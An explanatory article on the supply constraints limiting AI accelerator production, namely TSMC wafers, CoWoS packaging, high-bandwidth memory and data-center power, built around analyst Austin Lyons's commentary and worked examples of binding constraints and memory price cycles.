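# Austin Lyons on the supply limits of AI computing: chip packaging, memory and power

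## Who Austin Lyons is and what it takes to build and run an AI chip

Austin Lyons is a semiconductor analyst who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the companies that make them. He publishes the newsletter Chipstrat, works as a senior analyst at the technology research firm Creative Strategies, and hosts the podcast Semi Doped with Vikram Sekar. He often covers supply limits. AI companies want more accelerators (chips built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs) than the industry can deliver. Each accelerator needs processed silicon, fast memory, a package that joins the two, and a building with enough electricity to run it, so a shortage of any one of these limits the use of the others.

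### Lyons's background and method

According to his biography on the Semi Doped website, Lyons has a master's in electrical engineering from Illinois and an MBA from Iowa, and has worked in hardware engineering at Intel, software development at startups and nanoelectronics research. He then spent two years at John Deere as a product manager for autonomous tractors, as Bajarin (2025) noted in *Creative Strategies Welcomes Austin Lyons to the Team*. He had already started his newsletter, Chipstrat, when Creative Strategies hired him in February 2025. Chipstrat now has more than 10,000 free subscribers and over 100 paying ones, according to SideStack's *Chipstrat*, and a subscription costs $500 a year. Lyons describes his readers as technology leaders and investors. The five latest posts that Reletter's *Chipstrat* listed in November 2026 were all for paying subscribers, so most of his readers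 see little of his argument.

Lyons works largely from what companies disclose and what their executives tell him. Lyons (2025) opened a primer on Qualcomm's car business with a line from an earnings call, and in November 2026 he annotated AMD's quarterly call for subscribers. In April 2025 he met Intel executives at Intel Vision, his first event as an analyst. Semi Doped has carried interviews with a Microsoft manager about the company's Maia 200 accelerator, with a Meta vice president, and with the head of the chip startup MatX.

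Evidence of this kind comes early and from people who know their own order books, but they also have something to sell. A memory maker that reports more demand than it can meet is defending its prices, and a cloud company that blames slow growth on missing chips is giving the explanation that will bother its shareholders least. Lyons told the host of *Chiplets explained*, a podcast from the chip designer Arm, that an engineering background lets him push back on executives. That background helps him test technical claims, but it helps less with claims about how many wafers a supplier can spare, which are better checked by counting wafers.

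Creative Strategies advises technology companies, and Bajarin wrote that Chipstrat would feed the firm's "public and private analysis", without naming any clients. The firm also sells services to investors, including a "Strategic Investment Insights Program" listed in its *Research Archive*. As a guest of Arm, a company he covers, Lyons said that part of an analyst's job is to suggest how a company might improve its narrative. These ties are not unusual for an industry analyst, and they don't show that a client shaped any of his conclusions. He states some of his leanings openly. "I'm bullish on XPUs," he wrote in November 2026, using the industry's word for custom accelerators designed for one large customer.

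### From wafer to working server

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their AI accelerators, some with help from partners such as Broadcom or Marvell, and then hire a manufacturer to make them. That manufacturer is nearly always TSMC, in Taiwan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced capacity at about 90%. TSMC makes the chips on leading-edge wafers, which are silicon discs twelve inches across. Each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, the small rectangles that do the computing. Epoch AI gives a median price of $20,000 for a wafer made on the 3-nanometer process.

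Designers want each die to be as large as possible because large language models benefit from having more computing and memory in one place. Lyons told Arm that two things limit a die's size. The lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, and larger dies have a lower yield, meaning that a smaller share of them work. Ten random defects could ruin at most a sixth of the dies on a wafer that holds 60, but only one in 24 on a wafer that holds 240 dies a quarter of the size. So designers split the chip into several dies and join them afterwards. Lyons's example was AMD's MI300X, which combines eight GPU dies. A sister product replaces some of those with ordinary processor dies.

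The memory comes from other companies' factories. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and stack the dies vertically to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An accelerator needs HBM right beside its computing dies, because those dies are idle while they wait for data.

Advanced packaging connects the computing dies to the memory stacks. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring, which sits on a larger base. The memory has to arrive before packaging can begin, and a packaging failure can ruin both the dies and the memory already attached to them. TSMC dominates this step as well, though it has sent some of the work to the packaging firms ASE and Amkor. Intel offers a rival method, EMIB, which joins dies through small silicon bridges. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam,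 Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Google and Amazon have adopted EMIB to different degrees. Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer leaves the factory about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging, assembly and testing take roughly eight of those weeks.

The packaged accelerator then goes into a rack with processors, networking chips and cooling. Nvidia designs whole racks around its accelerators, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble them. The other chips in the rack add to the demand for wafers. Chiam and colleagues point out that the processor and the main switch chip in Nvidia's next racks need 3-nanometer wafers too.

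The last step is the building, which is put up by a hyperscaler (a company that runs cloud data centers at the largest scale, such as Amazon or Microsoft) or a specialist developer. The local utility decides when it can draw power. In *Semi Doped*, Sekar and Lyons followed the electricity from the substation through the building's utility room to the rack's power supply, then through two more converters to the chip. Their example was Nvidia's planned Kyber rack, which draws 600 kilowatts. At the usual 48 volts, that requires 12,500 amps, and the heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current. At 800 volts, the current falls to 750 amps, and the loss in the same conductor falls by a factor of nearly 280. The industry is therefore moving to higher voltage, using parts first developed for electric cars.

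### Binding constraints, shortages and high prices

Because an accelerator needs every one of these inputs, the scarcest sets the pace. Economists call it the binding constraint: the only input whose increase would raise output. If each capacity is expressed as the number of accelerators it could support, then

output = min(logic dies, memory, packaging, power).

The figures below are invented for illustration, in thousands of accelerators per quarter. "Power" means newly connected data-center space.

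| Case | Logic dies | Memory | Packaging | Power | Accelerators running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 | 100 | 80 | 110 | 80 |
| Double logic dies only | 240 | 100 | 80 | 110 | 80 |
| Double packaging only | 120 | 100 | 160 | 110 | 100 |
| Double packaging and memory | 120 | 200 | 160 | 110 | 110 |
| Double packaging, memory and power | 120 | 200 | 160 | 220 | 120 |

Doubling the supply of logic dies doesn't raise output, because there is no packaging capacity for the extra dies. Doubling packaging raises output by a quarter, because memory then runs out at 100. Doubling every input except logic dies raises output by half, at which point logic dies are the limit. If two inputs tie for scarcest, output rises only when both increase.

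The limit can also shift even if no factory changes its output. Nvidia's newer accelerators carry 50% more HBM than its first Blackwell generation, according to Chiam and colleagues. In the starting case, the same memory would then be enough for about 67 accelerators instead of 100, and memory would replace packaging as the limit.

A shortage of dies, memory or packaging stops an accelerator from being built, whereas a shortage of power leaves a finished one in a warehouse, where it can be used later. Finished chips can also go unused for other reasons. Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 accelerators at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, probably for Chinese customers once export approval came.

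A shortage is a looser idea than a binding constraint. It means that buyers want more than sellers offer at the going price, and it can affect many inputs at once. If customers in the example wanted 150,000 accelerators a quarter, all four inputs would be short at the starting point, but only more packaging would help. The distinction matters when reading Lyons's August 2025 post, which attributed Amazon's cloud troubles to both GPU shortages and power constraints. A company with many sites can lack chips at one and power at another, but at a single site usually only one of the two is the limit.

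A high price does not show that an input binds, either. A buyer who pays more and gets prompt delivery has a cost problem, but can keep building while the money lasts. Memory in late 2026 looks worse. Sean (2026), in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*, reported that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, put the price rise at six to seven times and warned that buyers might not get supply even then. An input can also bind tightly while its price stays below what a desperate buyer would pay, as with TSMC's scarce wafers, because TSMC chooses which customers get them.

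According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI inferred that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks. This is reasonable, because AI firms could in principle outbid phone makers for wafers but had few other buyers to outbid for CoWoS or HBM. However, the data doesn't show whether packaging or memory was the tighter limit. The small share of wafers also doesn't prove that AI firms could have gotten more at short notice, since other customers had already booked them.

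The constraint has moved, much as in the table. In July 2023, *AI Expansion*, by Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, named CoWoS as the primary limit on accelerators. By March 2026, their colleagues Chiam, Xie and Wang thought that packaging was easing and that wafers and memory were now the constraints. They saw no point in TSMC adding much more packaging than its wafer supply could fill. But TechInsights' *Chip Observer* forecasts that packaging will cap the semiconductor industry's growth in 2027. Four inputs are also a simplification. Stacy Rasgon, who covers chip stocks at Bernstein, says chipmaking tools, networking parts, power chips and ordinary processors have also run short in turn, according to Fireside Alpha's *Battle for the AI Data Center*.

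### How long each input takes to expand

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity more than doubled during 2024 and nearly doubled again in 2025, according to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI. This growth shows that large additions can arrive within a year, though a single line could take more or less time to build. Packaging additions also cost less than new wafer capacity. Advanced packaging gets between 10% and 20% of TSMC's capital spending, while advanced logic gets around 70%, Tom's Hardware reported.

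A logic factory takes far longer, three to five years from the decision to full production. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in remarks quoted by SemiWiki that building one takes two to three years and reaching full production takes another one to two. Money alone does not shorten this much, because the company has to build the cleanroom before it can install any tools.

Projects already under way arrive sooner. On its April 2026 earnings call, TSMC promised 3-nanometer production at a new Tainan factory in the first half of 2027 and said it was converting older 5-nanometer tools in the meantime, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. In October it added another Tainan factory, due in the first half of 2028, and moved its second Arizona plant up to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's call. The added factory would start production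 about 15 to 20 months after the announcement. That looks faster than Wei's rule, but work may have begun before the announcement, and the factory would reach full output only some time after production starts.

Memory makers face the same wait for cleanrooms. Sean reports that Micron's first new factory in Idaho will start processing wafers around mid-2027. Buyers who were short of memory in November 2026 therefore had to wait more than half a year for the plant to start, and longer for its wafers to be made into finished chips and, for HBM, stacked.

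According to the newsletter TechSoda, over two-thirds of planned AI infrastructure in the United States is idle until it can connect to power, but the figure doesn't include how long projects wait. Developers often plan more sites than they build, so faster connections would probably add less computing than that share suggests. Part of the delay comes from transformers, which require a special grade of electrical steel and engineers who can wind the coils by hand. TechSoda describes both as scarce.

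## Leading-edge wafers and CoWoS packaging

### Why accelerators outgrew a single die

For decades, designers got more computing out of a chip by shrinking its transistors. In *The Long Arc of Semiconductor Scaling*, Lyons (2025) traced this history from the separate transistors of the 1950s to Apple's M4, which has 28 billion on one die, and explained why this approach is getting harder. Transistors are nearing their minimum size, and manufacturing has become so expensive that a design needs large sales to pay for itself. A single die also requires every part of the chip to use the same process, even though analog circuits may work better on an older and cheaper one.

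When designers can't shrink transistors much further, they can still make a die larger, up to the maximum area that lithography allows (the "reticle limit"). Lyons (2025), in *Chiplets and the Future of System Design*, put this at around 800 square millimeters. Nvidia's Blackwell exceeds it by joining two dies of about that size with a link that carries 10 terabytes a second, so they work as one GPU. AMD divides its MI300 chips into more pieces and chooses a process for each. The computing dies use TSMC's 5-nanometer process, while the input-output circuits and cache use a cheaper 6-nanometer one because they don't benefit from finer transistors. Lyons treats this as a way to save money, but in a wafer shortage it also saves capacity, since moving parts to an older process leaves more of the newest wafers for computing.

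Lyons lists the drawbacks of splitting a chip in the same post. Signals between dies are slower and use more energy than signals within one, and heat builds up unevenly. One bad die can also spoil the whole package, so manufacturers have to test each die before assembly. If a package holds two computing dies and eight memory stacks, and each has a 1% chance of a fault that the tests miss, nearly 10% of packages would fail (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

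### How CoWoS joins dies and memory

Each stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, needs more than 1,000 wires to the accelerator beside it. Lyons quotes this figure from SemiAnalysis in *Eliyan: The Ultimate Chiplet Interconnect*, which Creative Strategies published in August 2025. An ordinary package substrate can't hold wires that close together, because its makers use methods similar to those for circuit boards. TSMC makes the interposer with chip lithography, which can. The basic process has four steps:

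1. TSMC prints fine wiring on a silicon wafer and adds vertical copper connections. This wafer will become the interposers.
2. Machines set tested computing dies and memory stacks side by side on the wafer and attach them through tiny solder bumps. This is the "chip on wafer" part of the name.
3. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, thins the wafer from behind until the vertical connections are exposed, and cuts it into modules.
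4. It solders each module to a substrate, whose coarser wiring leads to the circuit board.

This version is called CoWoS-S. CoWoS-L replaces the single sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges inside a layer of resin, which makes larger packages practical.

The industry counts CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers, which can mislead because interposers are growing. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, 张 reported, Wei said the company was mass-producing packages of five times the reticle size and developing versions of nine and 14 times. A twelve-inch wafer covers about 70,700 square millimeters. If a reticle covers 800 square millimeters, a wafer could hold at most 17 five-reticle interposers, nine nine-reticle interposers or six 14-reticle interposers. The real numbers are lower because rectangles leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer. TSMC could therefore double its CoWoS wafers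 and still ship about the same number of packages, though each would hold more silicon. To control costs, it is also developing CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

Lyons called interposer supply a "near-term constraint" and thought other drawbacks were more fundamental. Interposers are expensive, their solder bumps are fragile, and the layout puts heat-sensitive memory next to hot computing dies. He pointed to a 54-day training run at Meta in which HBM accounted for 17% of failures. This figure shows that memory fails often in large clusters, but not that its position in the package causes the failures.

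### Who gets TSMC's capacity

In the Eliyan post, Lyons wrote that CoWoS had been in short supply for years, which kept Nvidia's GPUs scarce, and that everyone building accelerators, whether GPUs or XPUs, wanted more of it. His colleague Ben Bajarin (2026) estimated in *Masters of the Supply Chain* that Nvidia had secured about 650,000 of TSMC's CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of the year's output. Bajarin's supply-chain contacts told him that Nvidia was also taking most of the capacity TSMC added. He expects smaller chip designers to miss their announced dates as a result.

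Even large companies have faced shortages. Google cut its 2026 target for TPUs by a million units because it couldn't get enough packaging, according to a TrendForce report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T heads for fab rollout this year*. TSMC also told Nvidia and Broadcom that it couldn't make as many chips as they wanted, according to a report in The Information cited in *TSMC’s capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung* (van Gerven, 2026).

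Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC as a "kingmaker" that favors AI companies over phone makers. Accelerators use large dies and complex packages, which bring TSMC more money, and their buyers commit years ahead. Makers of custom chips have benefited along with Nvidia. Broadcom, which helps Google build its TPUs, is set to rise from seventh to fourth among TSMC's customers in 2026, according to Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC*. Citing supply-chain sources, Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Amazon's chip unit has won more 3-nanometer capacity, but Nvidia and Apple still dominate.

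AMD's MI400 accelerators use TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process for their computing dies and 3-nanometer only for the supporting dies, Chiam and colleagues report. This reduces AMD's need for 3-nanometer wafers, but phone makers are moving to 2-nanometer as well, and Chen found that process in short supply too. Lyons compared AMD with Intel on supply in his November 2026 notes on AMD's quarter, according to Reletter. AMD has no factories, while Intel has its own factories and packaging lines. The shortage still affects Intel because it buys 3-nanometer wafers from TSMC for some of its PC processors.

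### EMIB and other ways around CoWoS

Intel's EMIB replaces the large interposer with silicon bridges set in the substrate wherever two dies meet. The bridges carry only the signals between those dies, and everything else goes through the substrate as usual. This uses much less silicon per package. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridge so that power can reach the dies from directly below.

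A customer can have TSMC make its dies and Intel package them with EMIB. This can relieve a shortage of CoWoS, but not of 3-nanometer wafers.

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues counted Google and Amazon among Intel's packaging customers. A month later, WIRED's sources still described Intel as in talks with both companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reportedly in talks with Google and Amazon over advanced packaging*. Intel had not confirmed either as a customer. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported in April that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said customers were willing to "prepay" for capacity, and that Intel expected firm commitments in the second half of 2026. Zinsner had once expected a few hundred million dollars from packaging, but he raised that to more than $1 billion on the first-quarter call, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES.

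It is also unclear how Intel's yield compares with TSMC's. Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* (2026) cites an analyst who put EMIB's yield at 90%. DIGITIMES's *TSMC finally catching up to AI packaging demand* reported in August that TSMC's CoWoS yield is above 98% on several AI products. If the two figures measure the same thing, Intel loses packages at five or more times TSMC's rate, possibly along with the dies and memory inside them. They may not be comparable, because TSMC's figure is for products already in high-volume production. Both companies also claim to lead on package size. Wei said he thought no one else could mass-produce packages of five times the reticle size, while Intel says its New Mexico site scales to eight times today and will scale to over 12 times by 2028. Both claims could be true, because Intel could be able to make packages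 of that size without being able to mass-produce them.

Lyons has been cautious about Intel's contract manufacturing. After Intel's customer event in spring 2025, he praised the company's change of culture but wrote that 18A, its most advanced process, "remains a challenge", according to a summary from Creative Strategies. In November 2026 he described Intel's custom-chip business as growing fast but not yet making XPUs. Packaging is an easier way for Intel to win customers, because they can use it without having to trust 18A.

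Outside packaging firms are another option. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200s for China. For the longer term, Lyons was interested in Eliyan, a startup whose circuits send signals in both directions over the same wire. Eliyan says this gives performance comparable to an interposer's on ordinary substrates, which many more suppliers can make. All three HBM makers have invested in Eliyan, as have Intel and TSMC's venture arm, but their investment doesn't show that its product can replace CoWoS in a large accelerator.

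### Packaging or wafers

In August 2025, the month of Lyons's Eliyan post, a report circulated that CoWoS lines were running at only 60% of capacity. It confused the supply chain, according to Chen and Chen's *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom*. If the report was right, some customers may have been short of the type of CoWoS they needed while other lines stood idle. Or dies and memory may have arrived late, in which case packaging was not the binding constraint. Any slack was gone by December, when TSMC had no CoWoS-S or CoWoS-L capacity left to sell, according to Taiwanese press reports cited in TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked* (2025).

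The argument that wafers will limit supply rests on AI chips moving to a new process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometer process, but its next generation, Rubin, moves to 3-nanometer, as do Google's and Amazon's newest chips. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI found that the big AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025, but that figure combines several advanced processes and predates most of the move to 3-nanometer. AI companies could use a small share of advanced silicon overall and still need more 3-nanometer wafers than TSMC can supply.

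Phone makers hold the largest block of 3-nanometer wafers that TSMC could divert, about 437,000 in 2026. Chiam and colleagues worked out what AI companies would gain from a share of them:

| Share of phone wafers diverted | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

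The larger case works out to about six Rubins per wafer, which seems low. A wafer has room for around 60 dies of the maximum size and each Rubin needs two, so a wafer could supply about 30 GPUs before defects. The estimate may allow for poor yields or for the other 3-nanometer chips in each server, and the gain could be larger than estimated. The extra GPUs would still need memory and packaging.

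Bajarin published his report on March 12, the same day as Chiam and colleagues, and put more weight on packaging than they did. He expected CoWoS supply to fall 25–30% short of demand through 2027. The two views are compatible, because packaging can fall short of orders even when wafers are the binding constraint. TSMC also sizes its packaging to its wafer supply, so packaging and wafers should often run short together.

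TSMC's own statements since then point to a shortage of both wafers and packaging. In June Wei told reporters that demand had outrun supply and that "we are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). According to *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026), 3-nanometer output reached a record 175,000 wafers a month in June and still fell short of demand. In July Wei called CoWoS "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), but he was answering a question about EMIB, a rival technology, so it suited him to stress strong demand. According to the August DIGITIMES report, TSMC was finally catching up with packaging demand, but in September Chen's sources still described CoWoS as in short supply.

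Wafers were probably the tighter limit for the industry as a whole in late 2026. Packaging can grow faster because its equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive, far less time than a new logic factory takes. Bajarin gives TSMC's target as 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Chen (2026) reports market talk of 200,000 or more in 2027 (*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Customers can also take packaging work to Intel or Amkor, while they have few good substitutes for TSMC's 3-nanometer process. The tighter limit can differ for a single company, though, because TSMC allocates wafers and packaging separately. For example, packaging was the limit for Google when it cut its TPU target.

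### TSMC's investment and Terafab

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, blames the shortage on TSMC's caution. He argued in early 2026 that the company had invested too little earlier in the decade and had become "a de facto brake" on AI construction (quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC is the de facto brake on the AI buildout*). Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* supports this with Wei's admission that the shortage was of chips, not power. Chiam and colleagues add that TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022.

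The timing weakens part of this argument. Factories take three to five years to reach full production, so TSMC would have had to approve much of the missing 2026 capacity between 2021 and 2023, when few of its customers were asking for it. The argument is stronger for 2023 and 2024, after the boom had started. TSMC had reason to wait, because it would be left with empty factories if demand fell, while its customers bear much of the cost of a shortage. It has since changed course. It plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way, 张 reports.

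Elon Musk's answer is to build his own factory. Terafab would make chips for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI at an expected cost of $20–25 billion, according to *How Elon Musk plans to make all of the microchips* (Brisbin, 2026). Intel joined the project in April 2026, and Lyons and Sekar discussed it on Semi Doped that month. According to the episode's notes, which don't attribute the view to either host, vertically integrated factories make sense but "the economics don't (yet!)", and Intel's role was a mystery. The cost supports the doubt about the economics, since Musk's whole budget is at most about two-fifths of what TSMC is spending in 2026 alone, and TSMC can spread its spending over many customers.

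By October TSMC was in talks about using Terafab's capacity. Wei said the ownership was open, but TSMC would have to run the factory, and he didn't want to leave business to others. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources took the call as a show of bargaining power. On Wei's terms, Terafab would add wafers, but Musk would still depend on TSMC to make them.

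## High-bandwidth memory and whether the shortage will last

### How an HBM stack is built

A DRAM chip stores each bit as charge in a tall, narrow capacitor, with one transistor to control it. Memory makers have designed their processes to prioritize fitting in as many of these cells as possible over speed. An accelerator needs both capacity and speed, which HBM provides by running thousands of short wires through a stack of DRAM dies.

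The memory maker etches holes through each DRAM wafer and fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It then thins the wafers, cuts them into dies and bonds perhaps 12 dies on top of a base die, which passes signals between the stack and the accelerator. HBM4, the generation in the newest accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, has 2,048 data connections per stack. If each carries 8 gigabits a second, the stack delivers about 2 terabytes a second.

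Twelve stacked dies hold 12 dies' worth of data, so stacking by itself doesn't use extra silicon. HBM needs more wafers because each die holds fewer bits and more dies go to waste. In *NVIDIA's Marvell Strategy, Is Memory Different This Time?, Intel's Ireland Fab*, the Semi Doped episode of April 3, 2026, Sekar explained that each via needs space around it with no memory cells. One fault can also spoil the whole stack, as with a CoWoS package. If each of 12 dies has a 2% chance of failing during assembly, more than a fifth of the stacks fail (1 − 0.98¹²).

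In the same episode, Lyons said that HBM takes about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4 might take four times as many. HBM would take three times as many if, for example, the vias and extra circuits halved the bits on a wafer and a third of the dies never ended up in a working stack (½ × ⅔ = ⅓).

### What HBM takes from ordinary memory

Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a week, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields one unit of memory. The factory then moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM.

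| Use of the 100 wafers | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary DRAM | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 to HBM, at three wafers per unit | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 |
| 20 to HBM, at four wafers per unit | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 26.7 to HBM, at four wafers per unit | 73.3 | 6.7 | 80 |

At three wafers per unit, the factory gives up 20 units of ordinary DRAM and gets fewer than seven of HBM. Its total output falls by 13% although it is as busy as before. If HBM4 takes four wafers per unit, the factory has to move nearly 27 wafers to HBM to make the same amount, and its output of ordinary DRAM falls by more than a quarter. Demand for accelerators can therefore cause a shortage of memory for phones and laptops.

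Memory prices rose quickly in 2026. DRAM prices doubled in a single quarter and makers of cheaper devices were in trouble, according to the notes to Semi Doped's *Memory Mayhem & AI Capex Madness*, from February 13. In April Sekar put the first-quarter rise in contract prices at about 95% and cited a TrendForce forecast of roughly 60% more in the second quarter. Together, those increases would triple the price in six months. If Intel's Lip-Bu Tan was measuring from the same starting point, the rise of six to seven times he described in late 2026 would mean that prices had doubled again since then. Memory prices alone account for $25 billion of Microsoft's capital spending in 2026, according to the notes to the May episode by Sekar and Lyons.

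The price increases also changed what memory makers want to produce. HBM takes three wafers to produce as many bits as one wafer of ordinary DRAM, so an HBM wafer brings in more money only if HBM sells for more than three times as much per bit. If it sells for five times as much, an HBM wafer earns about 1.7 times what an ordinary wafer does. If ordinary DRAM then triples in price while a contract fixes the HBM price, the HBM wafer earns only 0.56 times as much. Sekar said that companies such as Micron were making more from their other memory than from HBM. Lyons concluded that when a phone maker gives up a wafer, the memory maker has good reason to use it for server DRAM, which is simpler to make than HBM and probably has a better yield.

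Even if memory makers get more wafers, accelerator designers may not get more HBM, because they have to outbid server buyers. Existing HBM lines are unlikely to switch back, since Sekar described the conversion as expensive and one-way. Memory makers can still choose what to produce each time they build a new line or sign a new contract.

### Micron and Nvidia's Vera Rubin

Rumors circulated early in 2026 that Micron would supply none of the HBM4 for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's platform built around its Rubin GPUs. Lyons disagreed in the March 20 episode, *MicroLEDs Ain’t Dead, Micron Snags Vera Rubin*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just signed a Micron wafer in public, and Micron had announced that Nvidia had "designed in" its HBM4.

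Lyons distinguished between a part that is designed in and one that is qualified. A customer designs in a part when it plans a product around that part. The part is qualified later, when it passes the customer's tests and the customer approves it for volume orders. Lyons noted that no supplier had yet said its HBM4 was qualified, and he thought Micron had probably said all it was allowed to. He concluded that Micron would end up supplying Nvidia. Micron's statement is decent evidence that its share won't be zero, but a supplier can be designed in and still get few orders.

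Skeptics doubted that Micron's HBM4 would be fast enough for Nvidia, because Micron made the base die on a memory process, which favors density over fast transistors. The industry standard for HBM4 is about 8 gigabits per second per connection, but Sekar said that Nvidia had pushed its suppliers toward 11 to stay ahead of AMD. That would raise a stack's bandwidth from about 2 terabytes per second to 2.8. Micron insisted that its speeds were fine. Lyons replied that how many chips reach the speed matters as much as whether any can. If only half of the stacks are fast enough, each one that passes has to cover the cost of two, unless Micron can sell the slower ones elsewhere.

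AMD may be able to use memory that is too slow for Nvidia, because AMD gets its bandwidth from more stacks. AMD (2026) lists its MI455X accelerator with 432 gigabytes of HBM4 and 23.3 terabytes a second of bandwidth. If AMD uses 12 stacks of 36 gigabytes, each connection runs at about 7.6 gigabits a second, slightly below the HBM4 standard.

Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD was deploying the MI455X by the third quarter of 2026, so at least one supplier had gotten HBM4 into finished products. That doesn't show how Nvidia divides its orders. In March, Sekar expected Micron to get the smaller share and SK Hynix perhaps most of the business, but he said he didn't know the percentage. Samsung was also competing on speed, and its HBM4 was a topic of the May episode.

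Micron's share affects Nvidia's bargaining position more than the overall shortage. All three suppliers were short of wafers, so if Micron had lost an order, it would mostly have used the wafers for ordinary DRAM, which was at least as profitable. Nvidia, however, would have had to buy from two suppliers instead of three.

### Is this memory cycle different?

Sekar compared the memory business to pig farming. When pork is expensive, many farmers start raising pigs. The pigs all reach the market at about the same time, the price collapses, and farmers cut back until pork is scarce again. Economists call this the hog cycle. Memory makers follow the same pattern when they build factories.

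According to Sekar, memory industry veterans treat a drop in consumer buying as a sign that the peak has come. That sign was there in spring 2026. Memory was heading for 20% to 30% of the component cost of cheaper phones and PCs, and some manufacturers were considering making only premium models. Sekar had seen forecasts that PC shipments would fall by 12% or 13%.

The argument that this time is different has three premises: that AI demand will keep growing, that long-term supply agreements will hold, and that new factories will come too late to cause a glut soon. Lyons accepts a more cautious version of each.

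Lyons argued on March 20 that generative AI raises demand for memory more than personal computers or cloud computing did. Those increased the number of machines, but the software on each machine didn't need vastly more memory than before. Generative AI increases both the number of accelerators and the memory in each, by an order of magnitude or more. If both double, demand for memory quadruples. The effect on wafer supply is larger still, because high-bandwidth memory needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The 432 gigabytes in one MI455X use as much capacity as 1.3 to 1.7 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 80 to 108 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

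Sekar's record of past booms is evidence against this. Cloud companies and cryptocurrency miners each drove up memory prices, but neither bought enough to make up for the later fall in demand elsewhere. Lyons answered that data centers would take any wafers that phone makers gave up. This is plausible. If consumers and data centers each bought half of the world's DRAM, a 12% rise in data center purchases would offset a 12% fall in consumer purchases. Later events also support Lyons. Consumers had pulled back by April, yet in June Micron forecast higher sales and margins, and in November buyers were still short of memory. Fireside Alpha reports that Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein calls the boom a genuine surge in end demand, on a scale he has never seen.

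None of this accounts for a slowdown in AI spending. Data centers can replace phone makers as buyers, but if data centers cut back, phone makers couldn't buy the surplus at anything like 2026 prices. Even if spending keeps growing, memory makers will have too much capacity if they build for 40% growth and get 10%. Lyons conceded that he didn't know the hyperscalers' projections. He was sure memory makers discuss them with these customers, but said the future was still hard to predict.

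The agreements are supposed to reduce this risk. In the cloud boom, Sekar said, buyers signed for a quarter or a year, and the cycle ended as soon as they backed out. Now they sign for three to five years, and some contracts set a minimum price. Lyons asked whether the price was fixed or could move, which matters because a promise to buy a certain volume gives a memory maker little protection if the price can fall freely. Lyons suggested that committed volumes would let suppliers plan their capacity and might prevent a sudden crash.

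The busts that Sekar described can't show whether that will work, because they happened under short contracts. But he pointed out that a cloud company that turns down an allocation of HBM loses it to a competitor and goes to the back of the line, so it has a reason to order more than it needs. If every buyer needs 100 units and signs for 130, the suppliers see reliable demand for 130 and build for it. The agreements would then cause some of the excess they are meant to prevent. A buyer with too much memory would also push to renegotiate, and a memory maker that hopes to sell to the same company for the next decade might agree.

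The third premise is the safest one in the short run. On March 20 Lyons said that much of Micron's new capacity would come online around 2028. He listed a DRAM factory Micron had acquired in Taiwan and new factories in Idaho, New York and Singapore. The Singapore plant will make NAND, the flash memory used for storage, so it won't add any DRAM. The Idaho factory is due to start in mid-2027, which fits his date because a factory needs time to reach full output. HBM will also use much of the new plants' capacity. If the 100-wafer factory adds ten wafers and uses them all for HBM4, it makes only 2.5 more units of memory.

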